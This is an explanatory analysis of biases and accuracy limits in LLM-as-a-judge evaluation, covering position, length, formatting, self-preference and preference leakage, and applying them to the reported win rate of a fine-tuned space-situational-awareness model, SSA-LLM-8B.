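The seven-point fall on GPQA Diamond may not be statistically significant. The test has only 198 questions, so the fall is a difference of 14 answers. That would be significant only if there were no more than about 50 questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. Both models scored 60.10% when they reasoned before answering.

MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions, so a rise of almost three points is unlikely to be chance if the team used the full set. But SSA-LLM-8B also trained on 600,000 general samples, which could have caused the rise. With visible reasoning, its score was about a point lower than Qwen3-8B's. The two benchmarks suggest that fine-tuning left the model's general knowledge roughly unchanged. Neither contains a set of questions on space situational awareness, and none of the reported scores measures how many of the 1,644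 SSA-Test questions each model answered correctly.

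## Features of an answer that sway model judges

When two answers are equally right or equally wrong, a model judge's choice depends on something other than correctness, such as an answer's place in the pair, its length, its formatting, its tone or the model that wrote it. LMSYS reported in 2023 that model judges favoured answers for their position, length and authorship, even though the same judges mostly agreed with people. Newer judges still have these biases to varying degrees. To measure a bias, a researcher has to change one feature while keeping the quality of the answers the same, which is easy for position but hard for the other features.

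### Position

Swapping the order of the two answers and judging them again also tests for position bias. If the judge picks a different winner the second time, its choice depended on either the order or chance.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) ran this test on 1,120 pairs with three small judges. Llama 3 8B gave inconsistent verdicts on 76.2% of the pairs, Qwen3 4B on 44.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on 25.3%. Larger models did better, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 were still inconsistent in nearly a quarter of difficult cases, where the answers all came from one model and were similar in quality.

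These rates combine the effects of order and chance. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows how to separate the two. If a judge ignores the order and picks its preferred answer with probability p each time, its two verdicts name different winners with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. If a judge ignores the content and picks the first answer with probability q, this probability is q² + (1 − q)², which is at least 50%.

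Awuni and colleagues tested judges from four older families of open models. Gemma 2 reversed its choice on 78.8% of pairs when the two answers swapped places. That is too often for chance alone, and it matches the rate expected from a judge that picks the first answer 88% of the time. Qwen 2.5's rate was 42.1%, which could come from chance, a milder position bias or both.

Swapping the answers' positions offsets position bias but discards some information. If the judge reverses its choice after the swap, the pair counts as a draw, even if the judge had a slight real preference, and this moves the win rate towards 50%. If Qwen3-Max had reversed its choice on a quarter of the SSA-Test questions, SSA-LLM-8B's overall win rate of 82.21% would mean a win rate of about 93% on the rest. If Linghu and colleagues kept EvalScope's usual swap, position bias can't explain the high win rate.

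Other remedies make the judge more consistent. In Feng and colleagues' tests, having the judge write its own criteria first reduced inconsistency between the two orders by 16.1%. A panel of judges improved results by up to 15%, while longer reasoning helped only a little.

### Length

Longer answers usually say more, which makes it hard to separate the effects of length and content. One way to separate the two is to pair long answers with unrelated questions. Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues did this with clinical answers, which still received high scores, as described in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026). Uninformative answers have also scored high on automatic benchmarks.

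Another way to test the effect of length is to make the same model write longer answers. LMSYS raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's win rate this way, but some of the added detail may have been useful, so this doesn't isolate the effect of length either.

Length control, which AlpacaEval introduced in 2024, uses a regression instead. In simplified form, it fits this equation to the verdicts:

log-odds of a win = model's strength + b × length difference + question's difficulty.

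The coefficient b measures how much the odds change as one answer gets longer than the other. The equation includes a difficulty term because a hard question may both lead to longer answers and widen the gap between the models. Without that term, the regression would treat the wider gap as an effect of length. Once the program has fitted the equation, it sets the length difference to zero, predicts the result for each question and averages the predictions.

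Here is an example with 200 equally difficult questions. The domain model's answer is 100 words longer than the baseline's on half of them and 200 words longer on the other half. Two judges give the same overall win rate:

| | Wins when 100 words longer | Wins when 200 words longer | Win rate | Predicted win rate at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | 75 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 82.5% | 50% |
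| Second judge | 82 of 100 | 83 of 100 | 82.5% | 81% |

With the first judge, the domain model's odds of winning rise from 3:1 when its answer is 100 words longer than the baseline's to 9:1 when it is 200 words longer. Each extra 100 words triples the odds, so at equal length they would be 1:1, and adjusting for length removes the domain model's whole lead. Length hardly affects the second judge's choices, so the adjustment barely changes the domain model's win rate with that judge.

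The 50% in this example is an extrapolation, because none of the 200 pairs had answers of equal length. This weakness of the method is likely to be a problem for domain models, because fine-tuning can make nearly all of a model's answers longer than its parent's. A test with only two models also gives little information about how difficult each question is, so a developer would need other models' results on the same questions to estimate that.

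Controlling for length can hide improvements, especially in technical answers, because a longer answer may contain more useful information. An operator deciding whether to move a satellite needs a direction and a burn time, and including them makes the answer longer. If fine-tuning taught the model to include them, its win rate should rise, but length control may remove that gain. The adjusted win rate describes answers of equal length, but users will get answers whose lengths differ.

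It makes sense to publish both the unadjusted and the length-adjusted win rates. A large gap between them would show that length affects the result, but not whether the extra words were useful. Linghu and colleagues report only an unadjusted win rate and don't give answer lengths, although the word-overlap scores suggest that SSA-LLM-8B's answers were longer.

### Whether judges overrate length compared with people

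Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, dispute the assumption behind length control. They took 5,000 questions from Arena, each with two answers and a visitor's vote, and had model judges compare the same answers. Their statistical model treats the judge's preference as a combination of what people prefer and an extra effect for each feature of the answers:

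judge's score = β × human score + γ × difference in the feature.

γ is positive when the judge rewards the feature more than human voters do, and negative when it rewards the feature less. A judge with a negative γ may still reward the feature, since human voters may simply reward it more.

On technical questions, seven model judges gave less credit for length than Arena's voters did, with coefficients from −0.60 to −2.36, and more for bold text, with coefficients from +0.28 to +0.90. Each judge has its own scale, so the judge with the largest coefficient isn't necessarily the most biased.

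None of the differences on technical questions was statistically significant after a correction for testing many features. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest that the gaps arise mainly on non-technical questions, but note that splitting the data left fewer questions and less power to detect a difference. Across all 5,000 questions, both patterns were significant for every judge. The coefficients for technical questions are about as large and in the same direction, though the evidence for them is weaker.

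These results don't contradict the experiments in which judges rewarded length, because this study compares the judges with human voters, who may themselves give long answers too much credit. But if the aim is to predict people's votes, removing the effect of length could make the predictions worse. The judges' instructions also matter. Several judges in this study used a version of Arena-Hard-Auto's prompt, which favours concise answers, whereas Qwen3-Max's criteria included completeness.

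### Formatting and confident tone

Formatting is easier to isolate than length because a program can strip the heading and bold markup from an answer without changing its words. The judge can then compare each version with the same baseline answer. Style control isolates the effect of formatting statistically, by adding terms to the length regression for countable features such as headings, bold text and lists.

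The effect of formatting depends on the task. On Arena questions in general, Maia Polo and colleagues found coefficients of +0.25 to +0.77 for bold text among their six main judges. On BigGen Bench, where judges and people graded single answers, bold text made no clear difference, but four of the six judges gave significantly more credit than people did for code blocks.

Telling the judge how to treat formatting may not work well. When Maia Polo and colleagues instructed GPT-4o-mini to give lower scores to answers with headings, the coefficient for headings fell from −0.36 to −1.01, but the one for lists fell much further, from −0.17 to −3.06. The instruction apparently led the judge to penalise structured answers in general.

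Confident tone is harder to separate from content. A debris forecast that leaves out the tracking error sounds more confident, but it also makes a different claim. A fair test would change only phrases that add no information, such as "There is no doubt that". Style control doesn't usually adjust for tone, so a model that learned from uniformly confident reference answers could still gain an advantage from its tone.

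### Self-preference

A judge may prefer its own answers because it is biased or because they are better. Awuni and colleagues found that their first measure of bias mostly reflected which model family wrote the best answers, with a correlation of 0.95. It measured how much more often each family's judges favoured answers from their own family than answers from other families. Qwen 2.5 scored 16 percentage points and Yi 1.5 scored almost zero.

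Comparing different judges on the same answers shows whether they favour some models. Yi's answers won 49.7% of the time with a Yi judge and 42.1% with judges from the other three families, a difference of 7.6 points. The difference was also 7.6 points for Qwen, 8.4 for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama. No judge saw its own answers in this test, so the differences measure a preference for related models.

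Ansari and colleagues used the same approach with eight more recent models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. The models answered 620 questions from practising physicians, and each model ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model had written each one. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. All eight judges showed this bias, including those whose answers were among the weakest.

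Some of the 1.22 places comes from the other judges, because each one pushes its rivals down when it moves its own answer up. If all eight judges were equally biased, each would rank its own answer about 1.07 places higher than a neutral judge would. With seven opponents, that adds about 15 percentage points to the answer's win rate.

Other evidence of self-preference is less clear. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) compared the scores that ten judges gave to their own and other models' answers. Three judges scored their own answers significantly higher, and two scored them significantly lower. The apparent self-preference disappeared once the study controlled for other differences.

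The studies also define self-preference differently. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) counts a judge as biased only if it favours its own inferior answers more than similarly inferior answers from another model. The difference matters in technical fields, where a model that has learned a wrong formula will both write it and approve of it. Comparing different judges' verdicts on the same answer would count that approval as self-preference, although the cause is a lack of knowledge.

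Familiarity may explain much of judges' preference for related models. Awuni and colleagues measured the probability each judge assigned to each answer's text, which was about twice as high per token when the answer came from the judge's own model family. Accounting for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%, although the researchers caution that this association doesn't prove causation.

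If familiarity is the cause, hiding the models' names won't help much. Ansari and colleagues had already hidden the names in their main test, and revealing them reduced the bias slightly, by 0.09 places. The bias persisted with or without a list of criteria for the judges. *Beyond the Surface* (2025), which used three outside models as a reference standard, found that the style of the answers and the judge's later training could both affect self-preference. The simplest precaution is to use a judge from a model family that isn't in the comparison.

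### Preference leakage: judging a relative's student

A judge may favour a model whose training data was written by a model related to the judge. Fine-tuning on that data makes the student model write like its teacher, so a judge that favours the teacher's style may favour the student's too. Li and colleagues call this preference leakage.

One experiment tested whether a model judge favours models trained on its own answers. Three teacher models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, each answered the same 30,000 prompts. Separate copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B were then trained as students on each teacher's answers. The teachers judged pairs of students on Arena-Hard-Auto and AlpacaEval. Both students in a pair had the same starting model and training prompts, so only the source of the training answers differed.

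For each student, the researchers took the win rate its own teacher gave it and calculated how far this exceeded the average from the two teachers:

excess = (win rate from own teacher − average) ÷ average.

The preference leakage score is the mean of this excess for the two students. If two equally good students each win 60% of the time with their own teacher as judge and 40% with the other teacher, the average is 50% and the score is 20%. A score of 20% therefore means that a student's win rate is about ten percentage points higher with its own teacher as judge than with a neutral one.

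Leakage was large for the two pairs of teachers that included Gemini, and close to zero for GPT-4o and Llama. For the Mistral students, the average leakage score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. For the Qwen students, the scores for the same pairs were 27.9%, 21.9% and 1.7%. One possible reason for the difference is that GPT-4o and Llama write, or judge, in similar ways.

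The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers when asked. But a small classifier trained to identify which of the three students had written an answer was right 82.4% of the time, so the answers carried detectable traces of the teachers. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove their style but keep their meaning, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The starting figure differs from the main result because these scores came from a newer Gemini judge.

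The score also depended on the training method. It was 23.6% with supervised fine-tuning, but 5.2% when the teacher only chose between pairs of answers and the student learned from those choices. Smaller students showed more leakage than larger ones. The score also rose with the share of training data that came from the teacher, with no safe threshold.

A more recent study, *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026), found no clear leakage. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Granite-4.1-8B to coach dental hygiene students, using examples written by Claude Sonnet 5. They expected that if Claude Sonnet 5.5 favoured models trained on Claude Sonnet 5's examples, its scores would rise compared with GPT-6.1 Sol's as the number of examples grew from 1,000 to 3,800. This happened for Qwen3-8B on correctness and completeness, but the reverse happened for Granite-4.1-8B.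 No criterion showed the expected rise for both models.

This is reassuring, but the test is weaker than Li and colleagues' design. It had no student trained on another teacher's answers, so it would miss any bias that the first 1,000 examples had already created. It also used only 200 test scenarios, and the judges scored answers separately instead of comparing them.

Some corrections work after training. Li and colleagues tried several on human-labelled comparisons that included students of GPT-4. They measured how much more often the judge wrongly favoured the student than wrongly favoured its opponent. Adjusting the judge's scores with a separate set of examples reduced this figure from 17.8 to 7.3. Changing the prompt or paraphrasing the answers didn't reduce it.

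### Panels of judges

A panel combines the verdicts of several judges, usually by majority vote, so that one judge's bias has less effect. It works best if the judges come from different model families and none is related to the models in the test. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) used three judges, from Google, NVIDIA and Mistral, and excluded the families of both the teacher and the student. The judges checked answers against the source article instead of the teacher's answer, because comparison with the teacher would reward imitation. A finding counted as reliable only if it held with each judge separately.

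The choice of judges on a panel can change the result. In Awuni and colleagues' test, including one judge from the same family as one of the competing models changed 18.5% of outcomes compared with a balanced panel.

Adding more judges helps less if they make the same mistakes. If n equally reliable judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, the panel contains as much information as

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

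independent judges. With a correlation of 0.44, nine judges are worth only two, and no number of extra judges would raise the total above 2.3. Correlations can exist even between judges from different companies. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) points out that many models have learned from other models' outputs, so their agreement may reflect a shared source. A panel also can't correct a bias that all its members have, such as a liking for bold text.

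### The judge's relation to SSA-LLM-8B's training data

QWQ-Plus wrote the training answers for SSA-LLM-8B, Qwen-Max filtered them and Qwen3-Max judged the final comparison. Preference leakage could have helped SSA-LLM-8B, because only it had trained on these answers. A general preference for Qwen models wouldn't favour either side, since the baseline, Qwen3-8B, is also a Qwen model. Linghu and colleagues acknowledge that teacher models may pass their biases to the student, but don't discuss how this might affect the judge.

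Leakage is plausible in this test because the team used supervised fine-tuning on a fairly small model, and QWQ-Plus wrote at least 28% of the training samples. Filtering by Qwen-Max, which is related to the judge, may have added to the effect by keeping the answers Qwen-Max rated highly. But the baseline, Qwen3-8B, may also have learned from larger Qwen models, which would give it some of the same advantage.

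Li and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how large leakage can be. They measured it when the judge was the teacher itself, when it was a model from the same series (such as GPT-4 Turbo judging a student of GPT-4o), and when it was a more distant model from the same family. The last two columns of the table are estimates, based on the assumption that leakage multiplies the odds of winning by the same factor whatever the win rate.

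| Judge's relation to the teacher | Leakage score | Win rate for one of two equal students | SSA-LLM-8B's 82.21% with leakage removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% | 61.8% | 74.1% |
| Same series | 8.9% | 54.5% | 79.4% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% | 51.4% | 81.4% |

QWQ-Plus and Qwen3-Max are different models, so one of the lower two rows is more likely to apply. Even with the highest score in the study's main results, 37.1%, SSA-LLM-8B would still have a win rate of about 68%. Leakage alone is therefore unlikely to explain its lead over Qwen3-8B, though it could add to the effects of length and formatting.

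The easiest test would be to give the saved answers to a judge from outside the Qwen family. If the win rate stayed near 82%, leakage would be an unlikely explanation. If it fell, the result would be harder to interpret, because judges also differ in how they treat length, formatting and the criteria.

A better test would follow Li and colleagues' design. The team could have a model from another family, such as Llama, answer the same training questions, then train a second copy of Qwen3-8B on those answers. Qwen3-Max and a judge unrelated to either teacher would both compare the two copies. The unrelated judge would show which copy was better, and if Qwen3-Max favoured the copy trained on QWQ-Plus's answers more than that judge did, the difference would be evidence of leakage.

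With 1,644 questions and two closely matched copies, the margin of error on the difference between the judges' win rates would be at most about 3.4 points. That is small enough to detect the 4.5-point advantage in the table's "same series" row, but not the 1.4-point advantage for a more distant relative.

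## Whether a model judge can recognise a better technical answer

Even an unbiased judge must still tell which of two equally polished answers is correct. The earlier worked example assumed that when only one answer is right, the judge picks it 65% of the time. Several studies have measured something similar, and the rate varies greatly with the question, the judge and the information the judge is given.

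### Solving a problem and checking an answer

One argument is that a model judge can't reliably grade a problem that it can't solve. If two answers give different orbital periods and the judge has no answer key, it must either calculate the period itself or find an error in one of the answers. A judge that would have used the wrong formula is likely to approve the answer that makes the same mistake.

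Checking a technical answer can be easier than producing it. Finding the two prime factors of a large number is hard, but anyone can multiply them together to see whether they are right. Similarly, a judge can check the units in a derivation or substitute the result into the original equation. But these checks miss many technical errors. An answer that uses an outdated drag coefficient can be consistent from start to finish, and an answer can omit a necessary step without any single line being wrong.

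In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tested whether model judges can tell a right answer from a wrong one. They took exam questions, logic puzzles, competition mathematics and programming problems with known answers, and had GPT-4o answer each one several times. They kept the questions it got right only some of the time, and paired a right answer with a wrong one. This gave 350 pairs in which both answers came from GPT-4o and were similar in style. Each judge compared every pair in both orders, and was marked correct only if it chose the right answer both times, or chose it once and called a tie the other time.

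They also asked four of the models to solve the same problems:

| Model | All: solving | All: judging | Maths: solving | Maths: judging | Code: solving | Code: judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6% | 64.3% | 60.7% | 66.1% | 88.1% | 64.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.7% | 56.9% | 63.3% | 69.6% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 56.6% | 58.9% | 75.0% | 73.8% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3% | 47.1% | 37.5% | 64.3% | 64.3% | 26.2% |

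The four models ranked in the same order as judges as they did as solvers, which supports the first argument. But all four judged mathematics better than they solved it, and solved coding problems better than they judged them. A mistake in algebra is visible on the page, whereas a program can look correct and fail only on an unusual input.

The two kinds of percentage aren't strictly comparable, because guessing helps a judge more than a solver. A judge that saw each pair in both orders and guessed at random each time would be right both times on 25% of pairs, and one with arbitrary but stable preferences would average 50%. Some of the apparent advantage in judging mathematics may therefore be due to luck.

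A model that solves problems well doesn't necessarily judge answers well. In *RankJudge* (2026), which tests judges on multi-turn conversations, Claude Opus 4.7 ranked below Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model from the same company, and far below Gemini 3.1 Pro. Opus wrote only 549 tokens per match against Gemini's 1,723, so it may have ranked lower because it did less reasoning. But longer output isn't enough to make a good judge, since several mid-ranked judges wrote 7,000 to 10,000 tokens.

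### Agreement with experts

Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) ran an early test in specialised fields, reported in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*. They compared GPT-4's choices with those of ten experts in dietetics and ten in mental health, using 25 instructions in each field.

| Who agreed with the experts | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
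| GPT-4 with ordinary instructions | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4 told to act as an expert | 68% | 64% |
| Other experts | 75% | 72% |

These percentages look closer together than they are, because two judges who chose at random between two answers would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa, written κ, removes the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

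Developers usually validate a judge by its raw agreement with people, which overstates how well it can tell good answers from bad ones because some agreement happens by chance. If chance agreement is 50%, GPT-4's 64% agreement in dietetics becomes a κ of 0.28, and the experts' 75% becomes 0.50. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) makes the same criticism of raw agreement after testing 21 judges from nine providers.

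A judge could agree with individual experts more often than the 75% of the time that experts agree with each other. If experts depart from the majority view independently and equally often, 75% agreement between two experts implies that each sides with the majority about 85% of the time. A judge that always found the majority view would therefore agree with individual experts about 85% of the time.

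The study by Szymanski and colleagues is small, however. The four-point gain from telling GPT-4 to act as an expert amounts to one instruction out of 25, and the margin of error on the 64% figure is about 19 points if each instruction counts once. GPT-4 is also several generations old. It agreed with lay users more often, 80% of the time, so it seems to fall short in expertise rather than in judging generally.

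A stronger judge did similarly on SciArena, a site launched in 2025 where researchers compare two answers to a question about scientific literature and vote for the better one. OpenAI's o3, the best judge tested there, picked the researcher's choice 65.1% of the time. Votes also reflect taste, so not every disagreement was a technical mistake by the judge.

### Easy pairs and subtle errors

A judge's average accuracy over many pairs of answers can hide its weakness on the pairs that matter. Suppose a judge picks the better answer 95% of the time when the difference is obvious, and 55% of the time when it comes down to one subtle error. If 80% of the pairs in a validation test are obvious, the judge's accuracy is 87%. When a domain model is compared with its parent, most pairs may be subtle instead, since both models write fluent answers on the right topic. If only 20% of the pairs are obvious,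 the same judge's accuracy is 63%.

*FrontierFinance* (2026) shows that reliability can fall sharply on close calls. Three judges compared pairs of finance questions, rather than answers, for difficulty and rated how clear each decision was. Reversing the order of the questions changed the panel's combined decision in only 7% of 20,000 pairs overall, but the rate was 2% for decisions rated very clear and 28% for close ones. For the weakest judge alone, it was 44% on close calls.

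JudgeBench contains only hard pairs, so its scores better show how a judge handles a domain model's plausible mistakes. GPT-4o scored 56.6% with Arena-Hard-Auto's instructions. Models trained to reason at length before answering did much better. DeepSeek-R1 scored 73.1%, and o3-mini scored 80.9% on its highest reasoning setting. Scores have since risen a little further. In January 2026, Wizwand's *LLM-as-a-Judge on JudgeBench*, a score tracker, listed DeepSeek-V3 at 84.2% and a reasoning version of Qwen3-30B at 83.9%, compared with 60.4% for the older Qwen2.5-32B.

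The tracker's scores may not be directly comparable with the original ones, because they may cover more pairs. Four of its five highest scores correspond to a whole number of pairs out of 620, the total if the 350 pairs are combined with 270 that Tan and colleagues built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers.

The gains from reasoning were also uneven. Here is o3-mini at its lowest and highest settings:

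| Type of question | Low reasoning | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | 69.4% | 89.8% |
| Coding | 83.3% | 100% |
| Mathematics | 83.9% | 87.5% |
| Knowledge | 63.0% | 67.5% |

Extra reasoning helped a lot with puzzles and code, where the judge can work out everything it needs from the question. It helped much less with college-level exam questions in subjects such as physics and law, because a judge can't deduce a fact it never learned. Judging answers about space situational awareness takes both reasoning and knowledge. A judge could catch a wrong sign in an orbital derivation by working through it, but it would already have to know which sensor can track a small object in a high orbit.

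JudgeBench is still a limited test. *J4R* (2025) points out that its 350 pairs cover only mathematics, code, knowledge questions and logic puzzles. The margin of error on a score of 80% is about four points, and o3-mini's perfect score on coding is based on just 42 pairs.

A judge's accuracy can also vary widely between benchmarks. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports accuracy between 61.5% and 86.8% for one strong commercial judge across several benchmarks. It also tested a judge that scores answers by the similarity of their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. This judge got 47.5% on JudgeBench, no better than chance. Embedding similarity, like shared wording, is a poor guide to correctness.

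### What a correct reference answer adds

A judge that doesn't know the correct answer can be given it. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) measures how much this helps. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with full reference answers, spending about an hour on each. The team added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an older benchmark, and six models answered all 200. Three people marked each of the 1,200 answers, counting an answer as wrong if any part of it was wrong.

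In the pairwise test, five of the models were asked to pick the correct answer from pairs with one right and one wrong answer. They did this without a reference, with a reference they had written themselves, and with the human reference. The models had also answered the questions themselves, so Krumdick and colleagues could separate the questions each judge had got right from those it had got wrong. The table shows how closely three of the judges agreed with the human verdicts, measured by κ.

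| Judge | Its own answer was | No reference | Own reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Right | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Right | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Wrong | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

On evenly balanced pairs without ties, a κ of 0.30 means about 65% accuracy and 0.83 means about 92%. GPT-4o therefore judged well when it could answer the question itself or had the correct answer to compare with, and poorly otherwise. A reference mattered more than the size of the judge, since the small Qwen model with a human reference did better than GPT-4o without one on the questions each had got wrong.

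The middle column is relevant to the usual procedure because Arena-Hard-Auto's instructions tell the judge to write its own answer first. Writing an answer first improved agreement for all five judges on questions they could answer. On questions they couldn't answer, agreement fell for four judges and stayed the same for the fifth, though most of the drops were within the margin of error. The practice can still help on average. In JudgeBench, GPT-4o scored 56.6% with these instructions and 50.9% with a prompt that asked only for a verdict.

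Giving a judge a wrong reference answer is worse than giving it none. Krumdick and colleagues had people edit the references to reach the wrong result while keeping their style. Across the five judges, on questions GPT-4o could answer, κ was 0.21 with the wrong references, 0.46 with no reference and 0.69 with the correct human references. The judges mostly followed the wrong reference and rejected correct answers that contradicted it, although they occasionally identified the error and graded against the reference.

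Such mistakes occur in published benchmarks. GPT-4 wrote the 40 MT-Bench references, and 15 of them had a wrong result or invalid reasoning. A team could still have a model draft the references and pay specialists only to check them, since GPT-4o's answers gave a κ of 0.61 as references after people had confirmed that they were correct.

A reference answer is easy to add to a pairwise comparison. *Inject or Navigate?* (2026), a study of questions about legal documents, gives the judge a verified answer and asks which of two models' answers is closer to it on specific facts, such as dates, names and amounts. The instructions also cover how to compare a partial answer with "not found", which a general prompt leaves open. The partial answer wins if the reference confirms that the information exists, and loses if the reference confirms that it doesn't. The judge must not penalise extra detail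 just because the reference is brief.

Model judges still make mistakes when they have a reference answer, and these can all be in the same direction. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a model judge used official answers to mark GPT-4o's replies to questions about statutes, and agreed with human raters 88.3% of the time. It accepted hardly any wrong answers, but rejected many that the raters considered correct, often because they weren't specific enough. The judge marked 62.1% of GPT-4o's answers correct, while the human raters marked 72.0% correct. In a comparison with a baseline, such strictness would favour whichever model wrote the fuller answers.

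### When the judge has the answer and still misses the error

Matching a figure to a reference is simpler than deciding whether a legal argument works. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts. In the written part, candidates draft a judgment from the facts of a case and need 50 points out of 100 to pass. The real examining committee and GPT-4o both marked the models' judgments, and GPT-4o had the official criteria and the correct legal analysis in its prompt.

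| Model | Committee's total | GPT-4o's total | Committee, legal provisions (of 30) | GPT-4o, legal provisions (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

The committee found invented provisions, real provisions applied to the wrong issue, and contradictory reasoning. GPT-4o missed nearly all of these errors. Its scores for style and language were much closer to the committee's. It gave each model eight out of ten, while the committee gave seven, seven and three. The committee members admitted that the judgments had looked convincing at first glance.

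A pairwise comparison would have hidden most of this failure. If GPT-4o's totals decided the winners, it would agree with the committee on two of the three pairs, because both placed Bielik last. That 67% agreement is slightly higher than GPT-4's in dietetics, even though GPT-4o gave three failing papers at least 85 points each. The study covers only one case and three papers, which is too few to show how often this happens, and GPT-4o was already an old model in 2025.

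More recent judges do detect omissions of this kind. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes an essay from the Thai bar exam that reached the right conclusion without citing Section 1023/1, the decisive provision. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4 Pro all flagged the missing citation but rated the reasoning acceptable and gave marks of 5.5, 6 and 5.5. The human examiners gave 1, 7 and 8. One examiner thought the omission left almost nothing worth crediting, while another considered the provision implicit in the argument.

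On this essay, the models' scores were close to the examiners' average of 5.3 and far from the strictest examiner's score. The models had the relevant knowledge, and the disagreement was about how serious the omission was. A reference answer can settle that only if the experts have first agreed on how many points to deduct for each error.

### How much stronger judges have narrowed the gap

The gap has narrowed most where answers are clearly right or wrong. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) compared model judges with human marks on 200 attempted proofs. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the human pass-or-fail verdict on 85.5% of them, and GPT-OSS-120B did no worse at about a hundredth of the cost.

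The expensive judges were still better at grading fine differences in quality. Opus's marks had a rank correlation of 0.715 with the human marks, against 0.62 to 0.68 for the cheaper judges. A pairwise comparison depends on these finer distinctions when both answers pass or both fail.

Results in law are more mixed. *PLawBench* (2026), which marks legal work against a rubric, tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max as judges and chose Gemini because its marks were closest to the human experts'. GPT-5.1's correlations with the human marks ranged from 0.38 to 0.81, so even a recent judge may suit one part of a professional test but not another. Qwen3-Max, which was the judge for SSA-LLM-8B, matched the experts less closely than Gemini did.

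Using a larger model as the judge may not improve accuracy beyond a certain point. *AgentJudgeBench* tests judges on 3,808 tasks in which a model has to call a series of software tools, each depending on the results of earlier ones. Judges of every size levelled off at 77% to 82% accuracy on the hard tasks when they weren't given the correct answer. Giving them the correct answer sometimes reduced agreement, perhaps because these tasks can have more than one valid solution.

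Agreement between different judges is weaker evidence of progress. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), three small models from different companies judged three much stronger models on 615 questions and ranked them identically. Three models can be ranked in only six ways, so the judges could have agreed by chance, and they would also agree if they made the same mistakes. The ranking didn't depend on which judge marked the answers, but an expert might still have ranked the models differently.

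### Judging a model as strong as the judge

The models being judged improve along with the judges, so the gap can reopen. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy as a judge was 64.3% on pairs of GPT-4o's answers, but fell to 44.8% when Tan and colleagues rebuilt their test from Claude's own right and wrong answers. Some of the fall came from the new pairs being harder, since GPT-4o's accuracy also fell, from 56.6% on its own answers to 53.9% on Claude's. Most of it probably came from Claude rating its own wrong answers as plausible.

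A team can correct a judge's verdicts with a small number of expert ones, but this also works less well when the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that, in this case, no such correction can reduce the number of expert verdicts needed by more than half. If a team would need experts to check 1,000 answers without a model judge, it would still need them to check at least 500 with one. The savings in the paper's experiments were even smaller.

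*K-Bench* (2026) had the strongest models judge one another on real scientific requests. GPT-5.6 Sol beat Claude Opus 5 in 39.0% of 534 comparisons, lost 21.9% and tied the rest. But GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the three judges, and it scored Claude 1.8 points lower than the other two did. If the three judges count equally, that lowers Claude's average by 0.6 points, more than the 0.42 points by which Claude trailed. GPT-5.6 Sol may score every model more harshly, including itself, in which case the effect on the comparison would be smaller. The benchmark's next version is due to include a check with only neutral judges.

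A small domain model is easier for a model judge to assess. Qwen3-Max is far larger than SSA-LLM-8B and Qwen3-8B, and can presumably answer many questions that both get wrong. But *No Free Labels* suggests that its verdicts are trustworthy mainly on the questions it can answer, and Linghu and colleagues don't report how many of the 1,644 questions it can. Its general ability is only a rough guide to that number, because a large model may answer questions about orbital mechanics well and still do badly on how operators screen for collisions.

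Giving the judge the test set's reference answers would help only if they were correct, and specialists haven't checked them. If QWQ-Plus got a screening rule wrong, SSA-LLM-8B could have learned the mistake in training, and the reference answer, which came from the same pipeline, could repeat it. The judge would then prefer SSA-LLM-8B's wrong answer to Qwen3-8B's right one.

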